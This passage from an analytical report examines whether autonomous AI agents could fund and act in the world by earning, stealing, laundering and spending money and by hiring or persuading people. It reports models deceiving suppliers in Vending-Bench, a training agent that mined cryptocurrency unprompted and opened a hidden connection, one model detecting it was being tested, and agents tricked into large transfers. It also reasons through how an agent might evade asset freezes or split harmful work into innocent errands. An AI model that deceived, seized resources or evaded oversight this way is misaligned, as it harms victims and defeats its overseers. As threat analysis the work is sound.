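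Freelancing doesn't require inventing a business, because the client already knows what they want and has set aside money for it. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that human freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include video production, architecture, game development and data analysis, and are worth about $144,000 in all, an average of $600 each. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

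That result is a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is more useful to ask what score an agent would need. If an agent attempts n projects a month, each worth v, and clients accept a share p of them, its expected income is n × p × v. It breaks even when

p = C / (n × v)

where C is its monthly running cost. With C at $2,800, 40 projects a month and $600 a project, the agent needs a success rate of about 12 per cent. At the 2.5 per cent of the first results, it would earn $600 a month and lose $2,200.

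The real threshold is much higher than 12 per cent. An agent that succeeded at that rate would disappoint about seven clients out of eight, and would soon have no clients on any site with public reviews. It could do better by bidding only for projects it handles well, but competition is likely to lower prices for those projects first. An agent could still earn money by doing work that clients don't know models can do, though this opportunity tends to shrink as clients learn to use the models themselves.

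### Simulated profits

Agents look much more successful in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, designed by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers cheat, some deliveries fail and some customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end.

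The balances in the table come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column is the balance minus the starting $500, divided by 12. The human figure is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong strategy could achieve, not the result of a person who took the test.

| Player | Final balance | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
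| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,250 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $1,160 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $890 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $840 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $730 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 | about $5,200 |

All five models ended with at least 18 times their starting money, and no shop in the field trials has come close to that. But the score leaves out the cost of running the model, and even GPT-6 Astra's gain would not cover that cost for an agent that generated text continuously. One vending machine doesn't need an agent's full attention, so an agent might cover its costs by running several. The simulation leaves out the need to find good locations for them.

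The simulation also supplies the customers. It calculates each product's sales from a base level, a reference price, and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to a change in price. An agent that sets sensible prices and keeps the machine full will therefore sell its goods. In Stockholm, Mona could do both and still get fewer than ten purchases in a day.

Some simulated profit comes from behaviour that would be costly in a real business. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories when negotiating, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier could sue, demand payment in advance or warn other firms. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception or power-seeking seen in other recent Claude models, but earned much less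 than its predecessors. Luna ran on Opus 4.8 in August. Andon Market may therefore have lost money partly because its model was unusually honest and unusually bad at business, and a more ruthless model might have lost less.

A simulation can also make an agent look worse than it is. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a later test, says that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after recognising that it was in a simulation. It recalled the paper that describes the demand calculation, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, and placed orders too small to earn a wholesale discount. Its low score may be due more to its suspicions than to its trading ability.

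Vending-Bench is still good evidence that models can pursue a commercial goal over a long period without losing track of it, which was a serious weakness of the agent in the first phase of Project Vend. But it leaves out the problem that hurt the real shops most, so it is a poor guide to how much money models would make.

### Trading

Financial markets seem to remove the need to win over customers, because anyone can sell a widely traded asset at the market price within seconds. To make money, an agent needs only an account, some capital, and better predictions than the people and programs it trades against.

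In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a live contest called Alpha Arena. After 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5 per cent. The other four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost between 31 and 63 per cent. Together, the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $43,000.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Qwen3 Max was the best trader, or even a good one. Imagine a skilled trader whose average yearly gain equals the standard deviation of its yearly results, a common measure of how much they swing from year to year. Professional fund managers would be pleased with that record. Over a shorter period, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to the time t, measured in years, while the random swings shrink only with its square root. The ratio of skill to luck is therefore

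t / √t = √t

For 17 days, √(17/365) is about 0.22. If returns follow a normal distribution, this skilled trader would lose money in about 41 per cent of such contests, compared with 50 per cent for a trader with no skill and no fees to pay. The ratio would take four years to reach 2, the point at which statisticians usually begin to take a result seriously. Having several entrants makes it even harder to tell skill from luck, because one of them must come first even if none is skilled. The heavy losses are a little more informative than the wins, since they suggest that some of the models took very large risks. However, all six accounts traded similar assets over the same period, so they were not six independent tests.

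Trading also needs capital from the start, which an unowned agent lacks. An agent that earned 20 per cent a year, an excellent return, would need $168,000 to cover running costs of $2,800 a month. With $10,000, the same return would bring in only $2,000 a year, and the agent would run out of money in about four months. It could borrow to make larger bets, but a short run of bad luck could then wipe out its account. Trading could help an agent that already has plenty of money, but it is a poor way to start with little.

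### The revenue of AI companies

The results of these trials seem at odds with how much money AI brings in. Axios reported in late September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. This figure projects current income from subscriptions and regular use over a full year, rather than counting money already received, and the report may be wrong. But AI's earnings would still be large if the true figure were a small fraction of that. Anyone who says that AI can't make money has to explain why so many people and firms pay for it.

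For OpenAI's customers, the cost of running the model is the price they pay OpenAI. Business customers presumably expect the results to be worth more than that, and some of them must be right. So many combinations of a person and an AI system already meet the break-even condition. This is much stronger evidence of economic value than a few shops with bad locations, and we should hesitate to use the field trials to measure what AI labour is worth.

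What a person and an AI earn together is weaker evidence about what an agent could earn alone. The person decides which work is worth doing, finds the client, checks the result and takes responsibility if it is wrong. The trials removed some of that help and profits disappeared, but they were in retail, where margins are thin and AI has little advantage. Software would be a fairer test. If an agent can find and satisfy software clients without a person, it has a much better chance of covering its costs than Luna or Mona had. The main remaining dispute is whether the human share of the work is essential or merely customary, and that share should shrink as models improve.

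An AI that earns money doesn't necessarily control it. When an OpenAI model writes a program for a customer, the payment goes to OpenAI and the model can't spend any of it. Project Vend's agent produced income for the shop but couldn't buy a can of drink without a human. Luna had more control because it could choose what to buy with its debit card, but Andon Labs owned the account and could have cancelled the card. The income that AI produces for its owners could therefore grow to hundreds of billions of dollars while the income that agents control stays close to zero.

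Those billions still weaken the general claim that large-scale harm is too expensive for AI. With revenue of $70 billion a year, OpenAI would take in the full cost of the Manhattan Project, about $30 billion in today's money, in a little over five months. Most of its revenue presumably goes on chips, power and staff, but those are useful too. Such a company has plenty of resources, so our protection against an agent inside it is the difficulty of directing them without permission.

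People who want to use AI for harm don't face that difficulty, because they can spend whatever the agent earns. Anthropic pointed out in its account of the first office shop that criminals could use AI managers to raise money for their activities. Such a person can provide the bank account and judgement that the agents in these trials lacked, make the occasional phone call for them, and needs only a modest profit.

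## Stealing money, and keeping and spending it

The shops in Andon Labs' trials lost money mainly because too few people wanted to buy from them. A thief doesn't need customers or a better product than its rivals, so an agent that is bad at business might still cover its running costs by stealing. If it stole enough, a lack of capital would no longer hold it back.

There is a great deal of money to steal. Americans lost almost $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025, with more than a million victims, according to FBI figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion of this to investment fraud and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. True losses are probably much larger, because many victims never report the crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*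 (2026) relays an estimate of $148 billion from the Consumer Federation of America.

The FBI also counted scams involving AI for the first time. FOX 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. An agent that buys tokens costs $2,800 a month to run, so one such scam would cover more than a year. But the FBI was describing scammers who use AI to make fake profiles, identity documents and voice clones. The count shows that criminals have better tools, but it is very little evidence of whether an agent could run a scam alone.

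Thefts of cryptocurrency are fewer and larger. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*, cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that thieves stole more than $3.4 billion in 2025. Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025* puts the figure at $4.04 billion. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* reports that the security company Blockaid counted 212 thefts. Four of them accounted for about $707 million, and the others averaged almost $2 million each, which would keep a single agent running for decades.

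The largest sums, about $790 million in all, came from the misuse of secret keys that control funds. Attacks on flawed code were much more common but brought in far less. Yet most of the measured evidence about AI agents concerns flawed code.

### Tests on smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, the shared public record behind a cryptocurrency. They can hold and send money without anyone's approval, and some work as automated exchanges or lenders. A programming mistake may let a stranger withdraw other people's money. Because the code is often public, researchers can copy a contract into a simulation and measure how much an agent would have stolen.

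In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested AI models on 405 smart contracts that real thieves had robbed. Ten models together produced working attacks on 207 of them, worth $550 million in simulation. The models could have read about many of those thefts in their training data. On 34 contracts robbed after that data ended, three models together produced 19 working attacks and took up to $4.6 million in simulation, 92 per cent of it through two flaws.

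These totals overstate what an agent could earn, because the researchers chose contracts they knew were flawed. They also ran a more realistic test on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two flaws, which yielded $3,694 in simulation, but running the model cost $3,476, so the profit was $109 per flaw.

Better and cheaper models would improve that result. Xiao and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get 3.4 times as many successful attacks from the same budget as six months earlier. A similar improvement would cut the cost of finding each flaw from $1,738 to about $510 and raise the profit on each to more than $1,300. But the shortage of flaws would still limit the agent's income. The 2,849 contracts were those left from six months of launches on one blockchain after the researchers filtered out inactive and nearly empty ones. Even a free model would have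 made only about $600 a month from the two flaws, so an agent would have to find many more flaws or much richer contracts to earn much more.

An AI trying to steal money would also compete with other attackers and with defenders. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money that the other flaw had put at risk. Developers can use the same models to defend their contracts, and more cheaply. Checking one contract costs about $1.22, while the agent needed more than 1,400 such checks for each flaw it found. This helps little with contracts already in use, because developers usually can't change their code.

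Later models did much better on contracts with known flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stole from all 12 contracts in an updated test, taking $35 million in simulation. They calculate that the amount stolen by Anthropic's recent models has doubled every 0.7 months. That trend can't last long on the same test, because no model can take more than the contracts hold.

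Another set of tests is less alarming. On EVMbench, a benchmark built by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, the best model exploited 72 per cent of the smart contract flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) then reviewed the data and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested five agents on 22 thefts that happened after the models' release. The best agent spotted 65 per cent of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable attack.

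The agents failed every time, which is surprising because Claude Opus 4.5 had managed 13 out of 20 in the earlier Anthropic test. The amount of help the agents received probably explains much of the difference. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a tool for finding the best trades and a million units of cryptocurrency, worth more than half a billion dollars at 2025 prices, and they counted a contract as exploited if any of eight attempts worked. Peng and colleagues made their agents fetch the blockchain data and prepare the tokens for the attack without hints. Some flaws take almost no capital to exploit, so the starting money may not have mattered in every case. Still, success in a test that provides so much money is weak evidence that an agent could succeed without it.

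Mythos Preview came out after Peng and colleagues ran their experiments, and might well have succeeded where the older models failed. I wouldn't be reassured by the 110 failures for long, but they show how much of an agent's apparent income can depend on how the test is set up.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

An agent may also try to make money with someone else's computers, for example by mining cryptocurrency. Mining means running calculations that maintain a cryptocurrency's records, in return for new coins. The widely read Axios story *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* was about ROME, a model that a team affiliated with Alibaba was training to write software and use tools.

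*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper behind the story, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, some of it typical of mining. The researchers first suspected an outside attacker or a misconfigured network. But the alerts recurred across training runs, and their times matched episodes in the team's records when the agent was running code. Without any prompt to do so, the agent had used the team's GPUs for mining and, in one case, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.

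This is good evidence that training can produce unauthorised mining without anyone requesting it, but much weaker evidence that the agent wanted money. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, but its account doesn't identify a wallet, an amount earned or anything the agent meant to buy. The agent may have been pursuing resources, or it may have been trying out commands learned from the public code in its training data, which could easily include mining programs. To tell these apart, we would want to know whether the agent controlled the wallet and whether it changed its behaviour when mining stopped paying.

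"Freed itself" is also too strong, because the agent was still running on the team's servers. It was using the organisation's capital, and an ordinary firewall exposed it. An agent without an owner would gain little by doing the same, since renting GPUs generally costs much more than mining on them earns.

### Identity checks and cryptocurrency

The smart-contract tests ended once the simulated money reached the agent. A real thief also has to keep the money and find someone who will accept it.

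A bank account is a contract, so the bank needs a customer the law recognises, either a human being or an organisation such as a company, and an AI agent is neither. Banks must also check their customers' identities under what US regulators call "know your customer" rules. They usually check a person's name, address and identity document. They generally also ask who owns and controls a company, so an agent couldn't get round the check just by registering one. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes banks as a chokepoint where governments can monitor payments, stop them and freeze accounts.

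Cloud companies generally check less. Many accept an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and so rely on the bank that issued the card to have checked who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, but not domestic ones. A customer who can pay without a card also avoids the bank's check, and Qu and colleagues point out that some cloud services and sellers of model access already take cryptocurrency.

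Anyone who holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it without giving a name. No bank can close the wallet, and payments normally can't be reversed. Marino and Juels argue that this lets AI agents hold money in a way that ordinary finance doesn't allow.

Governments regain some control when people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods. Many exchanges check identities, and issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. Marino and Juels add that some exchanges enforce the rules badly and that criminals have other ways to disguise their payments. So an agent can receive cryptocurrency without a legal identity, but sometimes needs one to spend it.

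An agent without a bank also loses the protection a bank provides. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to send someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had found a way to give it commands. CryptoPotato reports that hackers tricked a third agent into approving a transfer of about $216,000 in May 2026. People persuaded the agent in Project Vend to give them discounts, and an equally gullible agent with a wallet could lose all the money it had stolen.

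### How much stolen money do thieves keep?

Critics of takeover scenarios argue that an AI system that depends on money could have its assets frozen, and that one with its own territory would face blockades and sanctions. The usual reply is that human criminals face the same measures and still do very well.

The success rate of the FBI's recovery team seems to support the critics. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the team handled 3,900 cases of attempted theft in 2025, worth $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. The FBI's separate figures for transfers within the United States show a slightly higher rate of 61 per cent, or $507 million out of $833 million. This implies a rate of about 53 per cent for the remaining transfers, which were presumably sent abroad.

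However, the $679 million was only about 3 per cent of the cybercrime losses Americans reported that year. The team's cases averaged almost $300,000, compared with roughly $20,000 per victim overall. A freeze also works only if the victim notices quickly and the money is still in a bank. More than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency, where both conditions are harder to meet. A thief who takes modest sums will therefore usually keep them.

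Investigators often know where stolen cryptocurrency has gone, but they can't always get it back. Burns Koven (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee for Chainalysis, said that tracing one payment to a scam can lead investigators to hundreds of other victims' payments and sometimes to the place where the scammers work. In February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. Two months later its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators could still trace about 69 per cent of the money but had frozen only 4 per cent.

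Stolen money is hard to recover partly because thieves move it quickly. Global Ledger found that in about 76 per cent of the hacks in 2025, the thieves moved the money before anyone had publicly reported the theft. Laundering it took about eight days in the first half of the year and 10.6 days in the second, as victims reacted faster. According to CryptoPotato, victims of attacks on flawed code sometimes freeze the funds or negotiate their return, while money taken with stolen keys usually disappears.

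Very large amounts get through. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, by Chainalysis' estimate. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* puts North Korea's total thefts at $6.75 billion, much of which reportedly pays for nuclear weapons. North Korea is one of the most heavily sanctioned countries in the world, so sanctions evidently don't stop a determined thief that has its own territory.

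I think this shows that asset freezes are not a hard barrier, but it is weaker evidence that an unowned agent could do the same. North Korea has a government, diplomats and thousands of trained people, and its main tactic, according to Chainalysis, is to get its own workers hired inside cryptocurrency companies. Ordinary criminals can pay helpers in person and open accounts in somebody's name. We also hear more about successful thieves than about those who lost their money and gave up.

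Freezes do little to stop an agent that only needs enough money to keep running, but much more to stop one that is saving for something expensive. Suppose an agent steals $20,000 at a time, and each theft carries a one-in-ten risk of losing all its savings. It has a 90 per cent chance of getting away with the first theft, which would fund it for seven months. To save $1 million, it would have to get away with 50 thefts in a row, which has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. The agent could improve its odds by spreading its savings over many wallets or by attempting one very large theft, though a large theft would attract more pursuers.

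### Payment systems for agents

Companies have been building lawful ways for agents to pay for things. Most are designed for agents that act on someone's behalf. Marino and Juels list several products that let an agent buy things for a consumer through existing card networks or bank accounts. Luna's debit card worked in much the same way, because the account belonged to Andon Labs.

Google and a group of payment companies announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. Users approve each purchase if they are present. Otherwise, they sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy only within them. In a dispute, the mandates help show whether the user, the agent's developer or the merchant was at fault. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which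 nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form binding contracts, but the parties are the people or firms that use the programs.

x402, an open standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, demands less. A website quotes a price, the agent pays in stablecoins from a wallet, and the website provides the service. The seller can ask who owns the wallet but doesn't have to. Qu and colleagues cite both AP2 and x402 as examples of how machines could pay without human involvement. That is true of AP2 only at the moment of purchase, since a person must have signed something beforehand. An unowned agent would find x402 much more useful, provided that the issuer of its stablecoins didn't freeze them.

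An agent that buys only computing and data might therefore never need a bank. It would have more trouble paying landlords, workers or suppliers of industrial equipment, who usually want an invoice in a real name and often a bank transfer. This would be less of an obstacle if more of them accepted stablecoins.

A person who uses AI to steal has no such trouble, and can spend modest proceeds from their own bank account without attracting much attention. Identity checks help mainly by giving police a name to look for afterwards, and the threat of prison deters some people. An AI agent inside a company can use accounts that have already passed the bank's checks, so a payment it diverts looks like the company's own. The company may notice, and has some chance of recovering the money if it went through a bank.

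Police couldn't imprison the unowned agent, so they could punish it only by taking its money or its servers. The agent has no identity or account, but it could pay a person to open an account for it. That person would then control the money, and the agent couldn't go to court if they kept it. Giving them a little money at a time would limit the loss, but also how much the agent could spend at once.

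## Getting physical work done through people, laboratories and robots

An agent with money still can't lift a box or run an experiment by itself. It needs a physical intermediary, which is a person, laboratory or machine that does physical work for the agent. People are the most versatile intermediaries and the easiest to find. An agent could pay them or persuade them to help.

### Paying people

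Many people already do jobs for clients they have never met. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could hire such workers through existing sites like Fiverr and Upwork. The agent could then use whatever skills they have, from driving a car to dealing with somebody face to face.

RentAHuman, a site that opened in February 2026, was designed to make this easier. Agents can search for workers and post jobs directly from software, and the site holds the payment until the work is finished. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the site's listings that month and found a median price of $25 per worker. An agent with the $2,000 monthly surplus in the earlier example could pay for 80 such jobs a month. It would have plenty of applicants, since the typical listing attracted 29 applications, and RentAHuman now advertises more than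 787,000 profiles.

Jobs are much scarcer than workers. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) searched the site at the end of May and found 779 tasks, but clients had already cancelled more than half of them. Two rival sites had one listing between them. The counts are also a poor measure of how much work people finished. Of the 37 listings marked as completed in February, 35 had no record of a worker being hired. One of the researchers did a small job as a test, but the client never accepted the application or paid.

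It is also unclear how many of the clients are agents. A third of the February listings were posted through software rather than the website, which suggests automation but doesn't prove it, because a person can use the same software. In May, only 9 per cent of tasks were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, but the labels are weak evidence, since all 99 listings posted through software in February were labelled "human". Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, quotes the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, as saying that people post most of the jobs.

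Unsupervised hiring by agents is possible but probably still rare. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that detected the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. The start-up investor Y Combinator's page about RentAHuman mentions a trial with an AI-managed laundromat.

The workers often don't know who they are working for, or why. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see a description of the task but not the client's larger aim, and have no reliable way to tell whether the client is a person or an AI agent. Some people take the work anyway. Pérez Colomé describes a job in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Somebody did it even though the client gave no reason.

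An agent could therefore divide a harmful project into errands that each look innocent. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. But such rules catch jobs that look suspicious by themselves, such as requests for help with fraud. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for filters that consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. These combinations are much harder to detect when the steps are on different sites or under different names.

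Dividing up the work also makes it harder to check. An agent can't see whether a worker did a job, so it has to ask for proof. YeckehZaare found that 37 per cent of tasks required a photo and 27 per cent a video. A photo is decent evidence that a worker delivered a parcel, but poor evidence that they assembled a machine correctly. Suppose a project takes 20 jobs at $25 each, and workers do each job properly nine times in ten. If the agent can recognise the failures and pay for those jobs again, it will need about 22 hires and spend about $560. If it can't, the chance that all 20 jobs are done properly is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰).

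Each worker an agent hires also adds to the risk that someone will report it. If one worker in a hundred goes to the police, the chance of being reported is 18 per cent for an agent that hires 20 people and 87 per cent for one that hires 200.

A person who uses AI to do harm needs such a site less, because they can run errands themselves. An agent inside a company may not need it either, since employees are used to following instructions that arrive by email. An agent with no owner would gain the most. It might not need a bank account, as 13 of the 303 listings offered payment in cryptocurrency. It would have more trouble offering steady work, which usually requires a legal employer. Andon Labs filled that role for the staff its shop agent hired.

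### Persuading people

Some plans need people who will take risks or stay loyal for years, and critics of takeover scenarios doubt that an AI agent could win that kind of support. Leaders such as Napoleon attracted followers through their presence, speeches and record of success, and it isn't clear how text or video could produce the same devotion. A human front man could provide the presence, but the agent would then depend on him. The agent could also use bribes and threats, though successful leaders have seldom relied mainly on those.

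This is a good objection to any plan that needs an army. It matters less when the agent needs a stranger to reveal a password or a technician to run one sample, because one person only has to comply once.

These smaller cases also fall under Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, four experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 conversations.

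In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

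| Human persuaders | Change in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The extra words let it make more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

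An AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in a phone call, where it can't deliver information much faster than a person can. But even the slowed-down AI equalled some of the best debaters in the world, and an agent can hold thousands of conversations at once.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than the control group, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more.

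The donors acted against their own interests only in a narrow financial sense, in that they gave up money and got nothing for it. Few people would say somebody who gives 21p to a children's charity has been harmed, and many donors were probably happy with their choice. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is probably about larger sacrifices, such as savings sent to a swindler or a leak that gets an employee fired. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes as low.

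The result still counts somewhat against the prediction. If AI is three times as good as professionals at obtaining small sacrifices, we need a reason to think it would be no better at obtaining large ones. There may be one, since people probably examine an expensive request more carefully or ask a friend about it. We would learn more from an experiment with donations of £100, or from one in which participants had to protect their own money from a persuader who might be lying. The simpler claim that AI can't out-argue trained people no longer holds for text conversations.

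The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later. These results support the critics' doubts about lasting loyalty, but participants had at most a few short conversations with a persuader on any one subject, and an agent that wrote to someone every day might have a longer-lasting effect.

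An agent wouldn't need to be persuasive on average if it could find the few people most willing to help. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, the output for a conversation as long as those in the experiments costs two to three cents, so 10,000 conversations would cost about $240 plus input. The harder problem is getting strangers to talk for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or about £2 for each ten-minute conversation, and each conversation produced an extra 21p for charity. If one person in 10,000 agreed to do something illegal, the other 9,999 could report the agent. It could reduce that risk by starting with innocent topics and making the real request only to the most promising people.

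### Laboratories that take instructions

Some laboratories can do skilled work for an agent without the agent recruiting each worker. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends a digital description of an experiment, including the samples, quantities and measurements. Software turns this into commands for machines that move small amounts of liquid, keep them at the right temperature and measure the result. The customer gets the data back and uses them to design the next round. The customer works entirely with files, so a language model can do the customer's part.

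OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein more cheaply, using a mixture that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. According to R&D World, GPT-5 designed and analysed 36,000 experiments over six months with minimal human intervention, and cut the cost to $422 per gram. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that this was 40 per cent below the previous best and that the yield per litre rose by 27 per cent.

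This is good evidence that a model can run the whole cycle of designing an experiment, reading the result and trying again. But the conditions were favourable. The protein glows, so a machine can measure the amount from its light, and each trial was small and safe. Most technologies are much harder to test. A new drug has to be tested on patients, and a new engine has to run for months. The project also improved a known process, which is easier than inventing one. Both companies that reported the success had a commercial interest in it.

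Automated laboratories can misread their results. In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside scientists re-examined the data and argued that none of the compounds was new. An AI agent that trusted such a laboratory could spend months building on a mistake, particularly if it had no independent expert to consult.

A laboratory's owner can also refuse an order or ask what it is for. An unowned agent would need an account, and a company that handles biological material has more reason than a server company to check its customers. But an agent inside a drug company might already have the access it needed. Protection would then depend on staff noticing an unusual experiment among thousands of routine ones.

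### Tacit knowledge and the novice trial

A person could also do the laboratory work with advice from AI. Whether this works depends partly on tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill. An experienced biologist can often see that cells are unhealthy, or notice a careless movement that could contaminate a sample, without being able to fully explain how, so someone who has read all the instructions may still fail. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme suffered from a lack of such skill.

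*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI can make up for inexperience. In the study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelling the steps in making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models, with their safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, without an instructor.

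Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The uncertainty range for that estimate runs from 0.74, which would mean a modest hindrance, to 2.62, which would mean a large benefit.

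The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished that it would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. It is stronger evidence against dramatic claims, since it makes a tenfold improvement on the typical task very unlikely, at least for novices using the models of that time.

The participants used models that are now old, from the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI o3 generations. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The models often recommended wrong genetic sequences and materials, errors that newer models and specialised biology software should make less often. The participants may also have used the models less effectively than practised users would. Two in five never uploaded a photograph for the AI to examine, although heavier use didn't predict success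 at growing cells. As of October 2026, nobody had published a comparable trial with that year's models.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. A real novice would have to solve those problems too, probably without attracting attention. So we can't estimate the risk just by adjusting the 5.2 per cent upwards for better models.

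The results also suggest that some tacit knowledge may be easier to acquire than critics assume. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants managed it even without AI. Far more of them failed to assemble DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that video can teach some of the skills that text can't. An AI that could watch a person work and correct them might make these skills even easier to learn.

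Machines may also learn some practical skills themselves. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that controls a laboratory robot, keeps a record of earlier attempts, and uses it in later ones without retraining the underlying model. The agent still has to make those attempts, so this reduces the need for a human teacher more than the need for practice.

### Robots

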